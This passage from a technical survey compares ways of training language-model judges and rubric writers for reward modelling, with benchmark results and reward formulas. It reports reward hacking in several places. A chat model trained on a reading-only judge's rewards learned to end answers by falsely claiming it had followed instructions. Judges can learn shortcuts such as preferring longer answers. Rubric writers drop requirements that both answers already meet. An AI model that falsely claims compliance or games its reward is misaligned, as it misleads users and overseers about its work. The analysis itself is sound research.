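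Song and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences that records how strong each preference was. They dropped pairs in which one answer was at most slightly better, then set δ to 0 when the annotators called an answer "better" and to 1 when they called it "much better". With a margin of 1, only the 8 and the 5 in the example would earn +1, because the other scores are too close for such a clear preference.

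Both choices seem to have helped. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, dropping the weak preferences raised the average of RM-Bench and JudgeBench from 70.7 to 72.9, and adding the margin raised it to 74.0. Using four samples for each answer instead of two raised the average from 71.6 to 74.0, but using eight did no better than four.

### Why the most natural reward failed

The estimate of P above suggests an obvious reward, which is to give each score its average value of σ against the other group. Song and colleagues tried this and several alternatives. For the preferred answer's scores in the example, the designs give:

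| Reward design | First 7 | 8 | 6 | Second 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of σ | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Share of the other scores it beats | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Beats the other group's average | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Beats the top of a 95% confidence interval for that average | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The first design made training collapse. Its reward keeps growing as the gap between the answers' scores grows, even after the judge has put them in the right order.

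GRPO makes this worse. If the preferred answer gets 9, 9, 9 and 10 while the other answer gets 1 every time, the σ rewards are 0.99966 for the 9s and 0.99988 for the 10. The difference is negligible, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the 10 still receives +1.73 and each 9 receives −0.58. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart at full strength. If the reward is instead +1 for any score above the other group's average, all four samples earn +1 and training stops pushing the scores apart.

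Song and colleagues found that score variance grew fastest during training under the σ reward. The confidence-interval design was stable, but it rewarded few samples. Comparing each score with the other group's mean or median gave the lowest variance and the best results.

### PaTaRM: graded rewards and adapted criteria

Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *PaTaRM*, arrived at almost the same rule independently, and published it at ACL 2026. In the notation above, their reward for a score of the preferred answer is

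R(cᵢ) = f(cᵢ − average(r)) if cᵢ > average(r), otherwise 0

and for a score of the other answer it is

R(rⱼ) = f(average(c) − rⱼ) if rⱼ < average(c), otherwise 0

The function f is 1.2 when the gap is at most 2 points and 1.4 when it is larger. Output loses 0.5 for wrong tags and 1 for an invalid score. No gap in the worked example is larger than 2, so every sample that passes earns 1.2 and the two that fail earn 0. After normalization, these rewards give the same values as IRPM's.

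PaTaRM's graded reward matters once the preferred answer's scores are all above the other answer's average. If those scores were 7, 7, 7 and 9 against an average of 6, IRPM without a margin would reward all four equally and stop learning from the pair. PaTaRM would still reward the 9 more, and would stop learning from the pair only when every gap was larger than 2 or none was. This threshold works much like IRPM's margin, and it avoids the σ reward's constant push for wider gaps.

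Jian and colleagues also tried a constant reward of 1.3 for every passing score, and the 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed late in training. They blame reward hacking, because a tiny gap earns the full reward and a larger one earns nothing more.

That may not be the whole explanation. Under standard GRPO, a constant reward of 1.3 or 0 has the same effect as IRPM's +1 or −1 with no margin, apart from the penalties for bad formatting. When Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge without their varying margin, it scored only about a point lower. PaTaRM also differs from IRPM in ways that could affect stability, because it goes through SFT before reinforcement learning, learns from different data, and generates some of its own criteria.

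Those criteria are of two kinds. The developers supply primary criteria for each type of task, and the judge adds one to three for the particular case. The judge then decides how to weigh them all and gives a single score. In an ablation, the primary criteria alone scored 80.4 on RewardBench, the judge's own criteria 81.2, and the combination 81.4. The combination is hardly better than the judge's own criteria, but Jian and colleagues report that training was less stable without the primary ones. These are the best scores each version reached during training, so they don't show any later decline.

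The judge adds criteria after reading the answer, and it reads only one answer at a time, so two answers to the same request can be scored on different criteria. Xie and colleagues' rule for turning rubric scores into a preference requires the same rubric for both answers. PaTaRM's reward discourages criteria that rank the answers in the wrong order, but it does not require the criteria to match.

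### Results against pairwise judges

The published scores allow a rough comparison of these judges with pairwise ones. RRM, in the table, is another pairwise judge that reasons before giving its verdict.

| Judge | Format | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | Pairwise | 70.4 | 82.2 |
| RM-R1-7B | Pairwise | 72.4 | 80.1 |
| J1-Llama-8B | Pairwise | 73.4 | 85.7 |
| IRPM-Llama-8B | Pointwise | 65.7 | 78.1 |
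| IRPM-Qwen3-8B | Pointwise | 77.9 | 85.7 |
| PaTaRM-Qwen3-8B | Pointwise | 78.7 | 84.3 |
| RRM-32B | Pairwise | 85.4 | 91.2 |
| RM-R1-32B | Pairwise | 83.9 | 90.9 |
| J1-Qwen-32B, trained on both formats | Pairwise | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| IRPM-Qwen3-32B | Pointwise | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| IRPM-Qwen3-32B, average of eight scores | Pointwise | 84.8 | 91.2 |

Among the smaller judges, the pointwise models built on Qwen3 look at least as good as the pairwise ones. Much of this is due to Qwen3. When IRPM and J1 start from the same Llama model, J1 scores more than seven points higher on both benchmarks. J1 also leads clearly at 32 billion parameters, where both start from Qwen3.

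J1 and IRPM had different training data, so for a fairer comparison Song and colleagues trained a pairwise judge, a scalar Bradley–Terry model and IRPM from the same Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 pairs. Averaged over RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the pairwise judge scored 77.7, IRPM 77.1 and the scalar model 71.6. IRPM came much closer to the pairwise judge than to the scalar model, which suggests that writing a critique and learning by reinforcement matter more than seeing both answers at once. In another test, with Qwen3-8B and an equal number of sampled judgments, the pairwise judge beat IRPM by 0.9 to 1.9 points.

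Song and colleagues report a JudgeBench score of 74.6 for their 32-billion-parameter IRPM judge and 71.4 for J1, but the two scores were calculated differently. IRPM's includes half a point for each tie, and 9.0% of the pairs were tied. J1's counts only pairs that it judged correctly in both orders. Without the half points, IRPM would score about 70.1, slightly less than J1.

Averaging eight sampled scores for each answer raised IRPM's average over four benchmarks from 77.2 to 81.4 and reduced ties from 8.2% of pairs to 0.47%. Each tie already counted as half a success, so breaking those ties perfectly would have added less than four points. Averaging must therefore also have corrected some wrong verdicts. This method requires 16 critiques for every pair.

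Jian and colleagues trained PaTaRM to score answers one at a time, then gave it a pairwise prompt without further training. On RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter judge scored 87.0 when it compared answers and 84.3 when it scored them separately. At 14 billion parameters, the figures were 89.7 and 87.2. Seeing both answers therefore added about two and a half points, even though the judge had been trained to score them separately.

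Jian and colleagues say the larger model beats all pairwise judges of its size, including R3, which they list at 88.2. But Anugraha and colleagues report 89.6 for their main 14-billion-parameter R3, so the lead over that version is 0.1.

PaTaRM's clearest advantage is over scalar models. The team trained a scalar Bradley–Terry model on the same data and from the same Qwen3-8B. It scored higher than PaTaRM on RewardBench (86.3 to 84.3) but much lower on RM-Bench (70.3 to 78.7). The gap comes from the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. The scalar model scored 56.2 there, and PaTaRM scored 74.7. The scalar model was slightly ahead on the easy part, where style favours the better answer. It had apparently learned to rely on style, which a written evaluation against criteria seems to discourage.

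### What comparisons cannot fix

All these methods teach a judge to rank answers to the same prompt correctly, but not what a score of 7 means. As with a scalar reward model, adding the same amount b(x) to every score for a prompt x does not change the comparisons between answers to x.

In the worked example, the judge could add 2 to all eight scores, raising the preferred answer's average from 7 to 9, and receive the same rewards. It could also subtract 4 from every score on a second prompt, where the answers were just as good. The worse answer to the first prompt would then score 8 and the better answer to the second would score 3, although the judge would still get every comparison in the training data right.

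The margins, IRPM's δ and PaTaRM's threshold of 2 points, give the judge a little more information about how large a clear difference should be. They roughly fix the size of a step on the scale, but not where the scale starts.

Something else has to supply the starting point. IRPM's prompt describes five bands of quality, from "Critical Failure" (0 to 1) to "Excellent" (8 to 10), and a capable language model will follow such descriptions to some extent before any training. J1's pointwise prompt specifies only that a higher score means a better answer. Whitehouse and colleagues found that the jointly trained J1 mostly gave scores between 8 and 10. Those scores may be reasonable or simply too generous, and pairwise labels can't establish which.

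An experiment with false labels shows how much of a judge's performance can come from what it already knew. Jian and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the training pairs, so the labels contained no information about quality. The scalar model fell to chance, but PaTaRM dropped and then partly recovered.

The first version of *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) attributed the recovery to it being easier for a language model to write a logical case for a correct label than for a false one. The published version instead attributes it to averaging over several samples, which helps preserve the ranking ability the judge gained in SFT. Either way, the recovery cannot have come from the random labels. A judge's standard for a high score may likewise come mostly from earlier training, which makes it hard to predict when that standard will fail.

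The offset b(x) doesn't matter when a developer chooses the best of several answers to one prompt, because it is the same for all of them. It doesn't affect GRPO either, which subtracts the average reward for each prompt and so cancels any amount common to all the answers. But it can matter when a developer uses scores across prompts, for example to keep only the training examples that score at least 7, or to compare a chatbot's average scores on two different sets of questions. Then b(x) could affect the result as much as the quality of the answers.

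Song and colleagues describe IRPM's scores as comparable across sets of candidates. This is true for a single prompt, since the judge scores each answer without seeing the others. In their analysis of why the method works, they claim only that scores are consistent "for a fixed prompt". The reward-model benchmarks that the three teams use don't test consistency across prompts. They consist of pairs of answers, so a judge whose scale varied widely from prompt to prompt could still do well on all of them.

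The most direct solution is to include some absolute labels. LMUnit does this through its squared error, and FairJudge relies on reference scores. The ratings should cover many kinds of prompt. A few hundred ratings for one kind could show that a judge scores those responses two points too high, but not that it scores poems too high and code too low. Correctness labels could also help, since a developer can reward a judge for scoring correct answers above a fixed value and incorrect ones below it. That would anchor one point on the scale for tasks with known solutions, but not for essays or advice.

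### Right for the wrong reasons

Verdicts are easy to check, but this also leads to the main objection to this kind of training. A judge can choose the better answer for a bad reason, and the reward will reinforce the reason along with the choice.

Lucky guesses are the less serious part of the problem. Suppose a judge finds a real flaw in one attempt out of five and guesses the rest of the time. It will be right in 60% of its attempts, and only a third of those correct judgments will rest on a real reason. But attempts with a real reason earn a reward of 1, while guesses earn 0.5 on average, so over many examples training still favours real reasons.

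A false reason that usually leads to the right verdict is more dangerous. If people preferred the longer answer in most training pairs, a judge could earn high rewards by favouring length and writing a critique to match. J1's consistency reward would not prevent this, because swapping the answers exposes a preference for whichever comes first but doesn't change which one is longer.

A judge trained on J1's synthetic data could also learn a shortcut. In the WildChat pairs, about three-quarters of the data, the worse answer responds to a slightly different request, so a judge could do well by checking only whether an answer is on topic. The pairwise J1-Qwen-32B evidently learned more than that, since it gained 11.6 points on the part of PPE Correctness drawn from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Both answers in those pairs address the same question, and the judge must decide which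 is correct.

A plausible critique can also contain a mistake that the reward does not penalize. In an example from Song and colleagues, IRPM evaluates a short C++ function that converts any angle to one between 0 and 2π. The critique includes the false claim that the result is always below 2π, lists some minor portability issues, and gives the function 7.5. For an angle just below zero, such as −0.0000000001, the function returns exactly its own value for 2π, because its number format is not precise enough to represent the difference. If 7.5 is on the correct side of the other answer's average score, training reinforces the whole critique, including the false claim.

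Song and colleagues checked whether IRPM's critiques support its scores. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 examined 1,000 critiques and approved 90.3% for coverage, 95.9% for factual correctness and 86.0% for relevance to the score. In a second test, GPT-5 read 2,000 critiques without the scores and guessed what they were. Its guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with IRPM's scores.

These results show that the critique matches the score, but not that it produced the score, because a judge that chose a score first and then wrote a matching critique would pass both tests. LMUnit's rationales were also rated highly, but they made its scores worse.

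There is better evidence that IRPM's critiques improve its accuracy. When Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to give only a score, without a critique, its accuracy fell from 77.9 to 76.8 on RM-Bench and from 70.0 to 66.4 on JudgeBench. The loss was larger on the benchmark with harder reasoning problems, where the judge can use a critique to work through the answer. The reverse happened with LMUnit, whose rationales came from imitation. Reinforcement learning at least rewards a judge for writing text that leads to a better score.

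One reply to the objection is to use a second model to help choose which reasoning the judge learns from. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and Zhou (2026) compare two ways of improving a judge's reasoning after a small amount of initial training. One is online reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward, as in J1. The other is offline and trains a critic model to help build good and bad examples of reasoning for the judge to learn from. They report that their approach beats both generative and classifier-based judges without extra human annotation. A critic can take account of more than the final verdict, but the original difficulty returns because someone has to make sure that the critic recognizes good reasoning.

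Jian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train PaTaRM to give explanations that reflect how it reaches its decisions. A developer could test whether they do by editing a critique before the judge writes its score. If a critique includes a sentence faulting an answer for giving the wrong cause of the lower boiling point, deleting that sentence should raise the score, and adding a false complaint should lower it. If the score stays the same after such edits, it does not depend on the reasons in the critique.

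## Judges that write their own rubrics and apply them

A judge's reasons are easier to test if it has to state its criteria before evaluating an answer. In rubric judging, a model writes criteria for the prompt, and a judge then checks an answer against them. The result depends heavily on the criteria. LMUnit, for example, did worse on RewardBench with tests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for each query than with a single general question. Several teams have therefore trained models to write criteria as well as to judge. Some use one model for both steps, and others use two.

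### DeepSeek-GRM: principles, critiques and scores in one output

DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge that DeepSeek introduced in 2025, writes its rubric and applies it in a single output. It reads a prompt with one or more answers and writes "principles", which are its criteria for that case. It then critiques the answers and scores each one separately, so the same format works for a single answer, a pair or a longer list.

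The training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, has two stages:

1. The model samples several judgments of each training example. The developers discard the judgments with wrong results and the examples that the model always gets right, then use SFT on what remains.
2. The model writes new judgments, and online reinforcement learning rewards those whose scores agree with the known label. With several answers, the best one must get the highest score.

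The principles have no reward of their own, so a useless one can survive if it appears in an output with the right scores.

Each new sample can contain different principles, so repeated sampling is more useful than with a fixed rubric. DeepSeek adds up the scores from several samples, which also gives a finer scale than any single score. But when the judge scores two answers in separate runs, it may apply different criteria to each, as PaTaRM can.

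### CE-RM: criteria that every answer shares

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, measured how much inconsistent criteria matter. They had Qwen3-Max, a large general-purpose model, score answers one at a time in three ways:

| How the judge gets its criteria | RewardBench (2 answers per prompt) | RewardBench 2 (4 answers) | RM-Bench (6 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It scores the answer directly | 90.0 | 76.7 | 79.8 |
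| It writes criteria after reading the prompt and the answer | 90.3 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| It writes criteria from the prompt alone and uses them for every answer | 90.6 | 79.8 | 83.0 |

Sharing the criteria adds 0.3 points with two answers per prompt, 1.0 with four and 1.5 with six. This fits the explanation that inconsistent criteria are more likely to cause a mistake when there are more answers, although the three benchmarks also differ in content and difficulty.

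When a judge applies the same criteria to every answer to a prompt, the scores are comparable among those answers but not across prompts. The judge can still base these shared criteria on the answers, as OpenRS does by using the differences between two answers.

Hu and colleagues then trained CE-RM-4B, a single 4-billion-parameter model that writes the criteria and applies them. It gives an answer a sub-score on each criterion and an overall score from 0 to 10 in half-point steps, which it can adjust for something the criteria missed. They first trained the model with SFT on 2,200 examples from Qwen3-Max, then with reinforcement learning on about 5,700 preference pairs. For each pair, the model wrote four sets of criteria and evaluated each answer twice under each set, for a total of 20 outputs.

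Suppose that under one set of criteria the preferred answer scores 7 and 8, and the other answer scores 6 and 7.5. The preferred answer has the higher score in three of the four comparisons, so the criteria get a reward of 0.75. The evaluation that gave the preferred answer an 8 gets a reward of 1 because 8 is higher than both of the other answer's scores. The evaluation that gave it a 7 gets 0.5 because 7 is higher than only one of them. The criteria therefore have their own reward, unlike the principles in DeepSeek-GRM.

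Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on the three benchmarks above from 76.5 to 81.1. Most of that gain remained when the team paired the trained evaluator with criteria written by the model from before reinforcement learning, which gave an average of 80.0. Hu and colleagues argue that the criteria are the more critical part to optimize, citing a test in which four sets of criteria with two evaluations each averaged 77.4 over five benchmarks, against 75.3 for three sets with three evaluations each. The experiment with swapped criteria is more direct evidence, and it suggests that learning to apply a rubric matters more than learning to write one, at least after the SFT stage.

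### OpenRubrics: two models trained by imitation

In October 2025, Liu, Xu and colleagues (*OpenRubrics*, 2026) used the other approach and trained two models. To make training data, they showed a language model a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and asked it for criteria that explain the preference. It wrote "hard rules" for the prompt's explicit requirements and "principles" for broader qualities such as sound reasoning. The same language model then compared the answers using its rubric, and the team kept the rubric only if the result matched the original preference.

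SFT on this data produced Rubric-RM, the pairwise judge whose formatting failures were described earlier. It consists of one Qwen3-8B model trained to write a rubric from the prompt alone and a second trained to choose between two answers using a rubric. Together they averaged 70.1 over ten tests, compared with 57.7 for a single Qwen3-8B that did both jobs without this training.

Imitation has two drawbacks here. The rubric writer gets no feedback on whether the judge can use its criteria, and it copies rubrics whose author had already seen both answers and knew which one had won. If the prompt required Spanish and both answers were in Spanish, a rubric that explains the preference need not mention the language. The requirement is then missing when the next answer is in English.

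### Rubric-ARM: train the judge first

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) address the lack of feedback in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their system, Rubric-ARM, also starts with SFT on two Qwen3-8B models, a rubric writer and a judge, then alternates between training each with GRPO. The judge gets one reward for choosing the preferred answer and another for addressing every criterion in the required format. The rubric writer gets a reward of 1 if the judge chooses the preferred answer using its rubric, and 0 otherwise.

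Each model's reward depends on the other, so training both at once would give each a moving target. Xu and colleagues therefore freeze one while they train the other, and they always start with the judge. Their reason is the amount of random variation in the updates. Let p be the probability that the judge is right with a given rubric, and let u be the gradient of the log-probability of the output in training. The variance of an update is

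judge, with a fixed rubric: p(1 − p) · ‖u‖²

rubric writer, with a fixed judge: average of p(1 − p) · ‖u‖² + variance of p · u across rubrics

A judge that is right 60% of the time gives p(1 − p) = 0.24, and one that is right 90% of the time gives 0.09. A better judge makes the rubric writer's rewards less noisy because fewer good rubrics fail through the judge's mistakes. The rubric writer has an extra term because different rubrics lead to different success rates. Xu and colleagues prove that the rubric writer's updates vary more than the judge's, under an assumption about the relative sizes of the two gradients. The proof does not show that starting with the judge produces a better final system.

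In an experiment, the average over ten tests fell from 74.8 to 72.4 when the rubric writer was trained first. Nearly three-quarters of the drop came from one test, the precise instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, where accuracy fell from 41.9 to 24.4. On the other nine, the average difference was about 0.8 points. The training order seems to matter, but less than the 2.4-point drop suggests.

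### Rubric-ARROW: the same idea with scores

Rubric-ARM's judge needs two answers. *RUBRIC-ARROW*, from May 2026, adapts the method to a judge that scores one answer at a time, again with two Qwen3-8B models. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Train both models briefly with SFT, using rubrics from OpenRubrics and judgments from GPT-5 mini.
2. Split the preference data into equal parts, one for each round.
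3. Freeze the rubric writer, have it write one rubric per prompt, and train the judge on those rubrics with GRPO.
4. Freeze the judge and train the rubric writer with GRPO.
5. Return to step 3 with the next part of the data. The team ran three rounds.

An answer's score is the weighted average from the first two sections, with a weight of 3 for each hard rule and 1 for each principle. In place of yes/no values, the formula uses the margin

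dₖ = P(true) − P(false)

which runs from −1 for a certain "false" to 1 for a certain "true".

**The judge's reward.** The judge evaluates each answer several times, and each evaluation earns 1 or 0 under IRPM's rule without a margin. The paper also calculates why it helps to compare each score with the other answer's average. If the scores vary normally with standard deviation σ, the true gap between the answers is Δ and there are n evaluations of each, the probability that a comparison comes out right is

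Φ(Δ / (σ√(1 + 1/n)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap equal to one standard deviation, this is 76% for one evaluation and 82% for the six that the team used. It can never exceed 84%, because each evaluation still has its own noise.

**The rubric writer's reward.** The rubric writer produces six rubrics for a prompt, and the frozen judge uses each one to score both answers. A rubric gets a reward of 1 if the preferred answer scores higher and −1 if it ties or scores lower. The shortest successful rubric gets 1.1 instead of 1 if the successful rubrics average at least five criteria. Removing this bonus lowered the average score over ten tests from 73.1 to 72.3.

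GRPO's usual normalization enlarges this small bonus. If all six rubrics for a pair succeed and one is shortest, the shortest gets a normalized reward of +2.24 and each of the others gets −0.45. For such pairs, training rewards only brevity until the average length drops below five criteria.

Reinforcement learning raised Rubric-ARROW's average from 69.3 to 73.1. That is 1.7 points lower than Rubric-ARM's average on the same ten tests, which suggests that seeing both answers still helps. Rubric-ARROW was slightly ahead on four of the tests and well behind on others, such as the Focus part of RewardBench 2, where it scored 80.8 and Rubric-ARM scored 89.4.

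### Breaking ties with probabilities

Yes/no verdicts often lead to ties because a rubric with few criteria allows few different scores. Answers A and B about boiling water tied at 0.67 because each failed one of three equally weighted criteria, although A gave the wrong cause and B was only one sentence too long.

Now suppose the judge's margins are 0.9, −0.9 and 0.9 for A. For B they are 0.9, 0.9 and −0.4, because the judge is less sure that B breaks the length limit. The averages are 0.30 for A and 0.47 for B. B wins, as it should, but only because the judge had trouble counting sentences, which doesn't make B's violation any less serious. Probabilities measure the judge's confidence, so they break ties well only if confidence follows quality.

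*RUBRIC-ARROW* tests this on two sets of pairs, with random probabilities as a control:

| Outcome with yes/no scores | InfoBench: right with the judge's probabilities | InfoBench: right with random ones | IFBench: right with the judge's probabilities | IFBench: right with random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 98 of 140 | 63 of 140 | 68 of 115 | 67 of 115 |
| Right | 305 of 312 | 160 of 312 | 234 of 255 | 130 of 255 |
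| Wrong | 5 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 13 of 74 | 38 of 74 |

More than a quarter of the pairs in each set were tied. Using the judge's probabilities to break the ties clearly helped on InfoBench, but on IFBench it got one more tied pair right than breaking them at random.

The random control is easy to beat overall because it also scrambles pairs that yes/no scores had already decided. A fairer comparison would keep the yes/no scores and toss a coin for each tie. By that standard, the probabilities raise accuracy from about 78% to 84% on InfoBench, but only from 70% to 71% on IFBench. The probabilities still give GRPO useful variation in rewards, which a coin toss would not.

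### ReVeR: graded principles as the tie-breaker

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* handles ties differently. Its system, ReVeR, consists of a rubric writer and a judge with 4 billion parameters each. The judge marks every hard rule 0 or 1 and every principle from 0 to 100. With P principles, the score is

S = (number of hard rules met) + (sum of principle scores) / (101 · P)

The second part is always less than 1, so the answer that meets more hard rules wins, and the principles decide only when both answers meet the same number.

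Across the paper's benchmarks, 41–42% of pairs tied on the hard rules, and the principles then favoured the preferred answer in 58–59% of those pairs. If ties counted as errors, the principles would add about 24 points to overall accuracy. Tossing a coin for each tie would produce most of that gain, and the principles add only about 3.5 points more.

The principles are also less reliable on some kinds of prompt. On the instruction-following part of RubricBench, a test with rubrics by human experts, the version of ReVeR trained only with SFT was right about 75.8% of the pairs that hard rules decided. It was right about 43.4% of those that principles decided, which is worse than chance. Principles decide only the pairs that hard rules leave tied, and these are probably harder.

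### Evidence from programs

Many hard rules, such as a word limit, a forbidden term or a valid file format, are mechanical. Language models are bad at checking these by reading, so ReVeR's judge can write a short Python program, run it and base its verdict on the result. It uses ordinary reasoning for criteria such as relevance. It can run up to three programs per answer, so it can fix one that fails. If it still lacks evidence that an answer meets a hard rule, it must give a 0.

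In one test, a user asks for a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. Neither answer names a college, but the first contains 16 p's and the second 13. ReVeR and Rubric-ARM both included the letter requirement in their rubrics. ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a program and chose the first answer in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's judge only read the answers and chose the second every time, once explaining that only the second met the requirement.

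After SFT, ReVeR was right on 81.4% of answer pairs from IFEval, where programs can check whether an answer follows the instructions, compared with 70.8% for Rubric-ARM. TIR-Judge-8B, another judge that runs code, reached 83.0%. The untrained model that ReVeR started from had the same tools but scored 70.7%, so a judge also has to learn when and how to use them. Tools help less with ordinary chat. On the easier chat section of RewardBench, ReVeR scored 81.0 and Rubric-ARM 89.4.

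A judge that only reads is also easier to fool than one that counts, because an answer's claim to contain 15 p's may sway a reader but can't change the count. ReVeR used Rubric-ARM's rewards to train a chat model with GRPO and tested it on 541 IFEval prompts. The trained model ended 56 of its answers by claiming that it had followed the instructions, up from one before training. Its average IFEval score fell from 77.0 to 73.8.

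### Rubrics that rank well and leave things out

ReVeR's training data avoid the problem with OpenRubrics' rubrics. The teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote each rubric without seeing any answers and then judged the two answers separately, without knowing which one people preferred. The team used the preference only to decide which pairs to keep. This left 30,310 of 41,388, and SFT on them produced both models.

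The team then trained the rubric writer with GRPO, using almost the same reward as Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW. The reward was 1 if the preferred answer scored higher and 0 for a tie. The average score over 11 tests rose from 68.1 to 69.1, but the rubrics became less like those of human experts. On instruction-following prompts, the F1 score for agreement with expert criteria fell from 46.3 to 38.1, and the share of hard rules fell from 66.1% to 52.5%.

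The lost criteria included plain requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish or in capital letters. They were lost because including a requirement that both answers meet adds no reward, while a graded principle can separate the answers and avoid a tie. Rubric-ARROW's bonus for short rubrics may make this worse, because dropping such a requirement shortens the rubric without changing the ranking.

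The omission hardly affects scores on a benchmark of fixed pairs, but it matters when the rubric is used to reward new answers, because a model in training could stop writing in Spanish without losing any reward.

### One model or two?

The ReVeR paper tested most of these systems on the same 11 benchmarks:

| System | Models | How the judge sees answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | Two, 8 billion parameters each | In pairs | 63.9 |
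| CE-RM | One, 4 billion | One at a time | 64.0 |
| Rubric-ARM | Two, 8 billion each | In pairs | 66.3 |
| ReVeR, SFT only | Two, 4 billion each | One at a time, with tools | 68.1 |
| ReVeR, with GRPO for the rubric writer | Two, 4 billion each | One at a time, with tools | 69.1 |

The two-model systems with the best scores also have other advantages, such as tools or more training data, and none of these papers trains both a shared model and two separate models on the same data. CE-RM shows that freezing one part is not essential, since it updates rubric writing and judging together and its scores became steadier as training went on. A single model is simpler to run, but two models let a developer replace the judge without changing the rubrics, or use a much smaller model for the step that runs most often.

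### How small can the judge be?

Checking criteria takes most of the computation, because each prompt needs only one rubric, while every new answer needs a check on every criterion. In an August 2026 study, Xie and colleagues asked how small a model can do the checking. They built two test sets with labels from GPT-4o. The general set has 1,042 questions with four answers each and six criteria per question, which gives 25,008 labels. The science set has 1,500 questions with two answers each and 6 to 11 criteria per question.

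The table extends the earlier comparison of written verdicts, "Yes" probabilities and a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. The science columns give macro-F1, as in that comparison, and the general column gives weighted accuracy. The last column gives the science score of a model trained with the classifier's rewards.

| Size of Qwen3 judge | Science, written | Science, probability | Science, classifier | General, classifier | Model trained with the classifier |
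|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.802 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.875 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.913 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.914 | 0.506 |

On the science questions, even the smallest model labels criteria better with the classifier than the largest model does by writing out its labels. The classifier needs little data. Labels for 100 questions were enough for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to reach 0.805. A change of material affects the classifier more than a shortage of data does. Its score fell to 0.741 on a larger set that included answers from two unfamiliar models. On medical questions, a version trained on science reached 0.718, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medicine.

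Xie and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, changing only the judge between runs. GPT-4o graded the results against the science rubrics. The model scored 0.232 before training, 0.643 after training with rewards from the 1.7-billion-parameter classifier, and 0.594 after training with written verdicts from an 8-billion-parameter judge. Judging with written verdicts took 10.7 times as long, 25.0 hours against 2.3. The whole run with written verdicts was only about a quarter longer, because judging ran in parallel and the other steps took the same time.

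As in the earlier tests, the classifier has some advantage because it learned from GPT-4o's labels. Two other checks suggest the trained model did improve on the starting model. Human annotators preferred its answer in 72 of 100 cases, and its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. Neither check included the model trained with written verdicts, so they don't show which judge was better.

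The larger classifiers were more accurate on fixed answers, but the models trained with them were worse. Xie and colleagues found that these classifiers scored many answers close to the limit of the scale. That leaves GRPO few differences between answers to learn from, even if most of the individual labels are correct.

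## Whether sharing one model helps or hurts each judging task

The rubric systems don't show whether one model or two works better, but a few experiments on scoring and comparing provide better evidence. The ideal test would train three judges from the same starting model on the same data: one that only scores, one that only compares and one that does both. Most published comparisons also change the starting model, its size or the data, which often affect the results more than sharing does.

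### Averaging the weights of two judges

Prometheus 2, the 2024 judge from Kim, Suk and colleagues, began as two copies of the same language model. One copy learned to score single answers and the other learned to compare pairs. The team then merged them by averaging their weights:

θ_merged = α · θ_score + (1 − α) · θ_compare

When α is 0.5, both judges count equally. If a weight starts at 0.50 and moves to 0.58 in the scoring judge and 0.46 in the comparing judge, it ends up at 0.52, the average of the two.

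Averaging the weights of two judges can work because fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly. When the changes are this small, a model's outputs change roughly in proportion to them, so the merged model behaves a little like a blend of the two judges. Both judges must be fine-tuned from the same starting model. Averaging two unrelated networks would usually produce nonsense, since the weight at a given position has a different function in each.

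Kim and colleagues reported that the merged judge beat judges trained on one format, and also beat a judge trained on both formats together. The second result is surprising, because joint training uses the same data and can adjust every weight to suit both tasks. One possible explanation is interference. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two tasks' losses, a small training step of size η on the first task changes the second task's loss by about

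−η · (g₁ · g₂)

When the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, this number is positive and the second task gets worse. Merging avoids this conflict during training, but opposite changes still partly cancel when the weights are averaged.

Prometheus 2 now performs well below newer judges. Xu and colleagues list correlations of 0.47 on FLASK and 0.50 on BiGGen Bench for its 7-billion-parameter version, compared with 0.60 and 0.645 for LMUnit-8B. The starting models and data also differ, so the gap isn't evidence against merging.

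### Merging reward models for legal answers

Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, merged models that judge different qualities. They trained three scalar reward models for Chinese legal answers. The first judges writing style. The second, called Element, checks whether an answer deals properly with the people, facts, statutes and decision in a case. The third, called Chain, judges the legal reasoning. All three start from the same weights θ₀ and learn from pairs through the Bradley–Terry loss. The merging formula is

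θ_merged = θ₀ + τ_style + τ_element + τ_chain

where each τ is the change that training made to the weights. Prometheus 2 averages the changes, while this formula adds them in full. The weight in the earlier example would become 0.54 instead of 0.52.

Cai and colleagues had reason to expect little interference, because the three sets of changes hardly overlapped. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, had an average size of at most 0.03 and never exceeded 0.14. The results were still uneven:

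| Model | Style (accuracy) | Element (average of five legal tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for the quality | 81.75 | 66.32 |
| Merged model | 69.75 | 65.77 |
| Skywork-Qwen, a general reward model | 78.50 | 68.04 |

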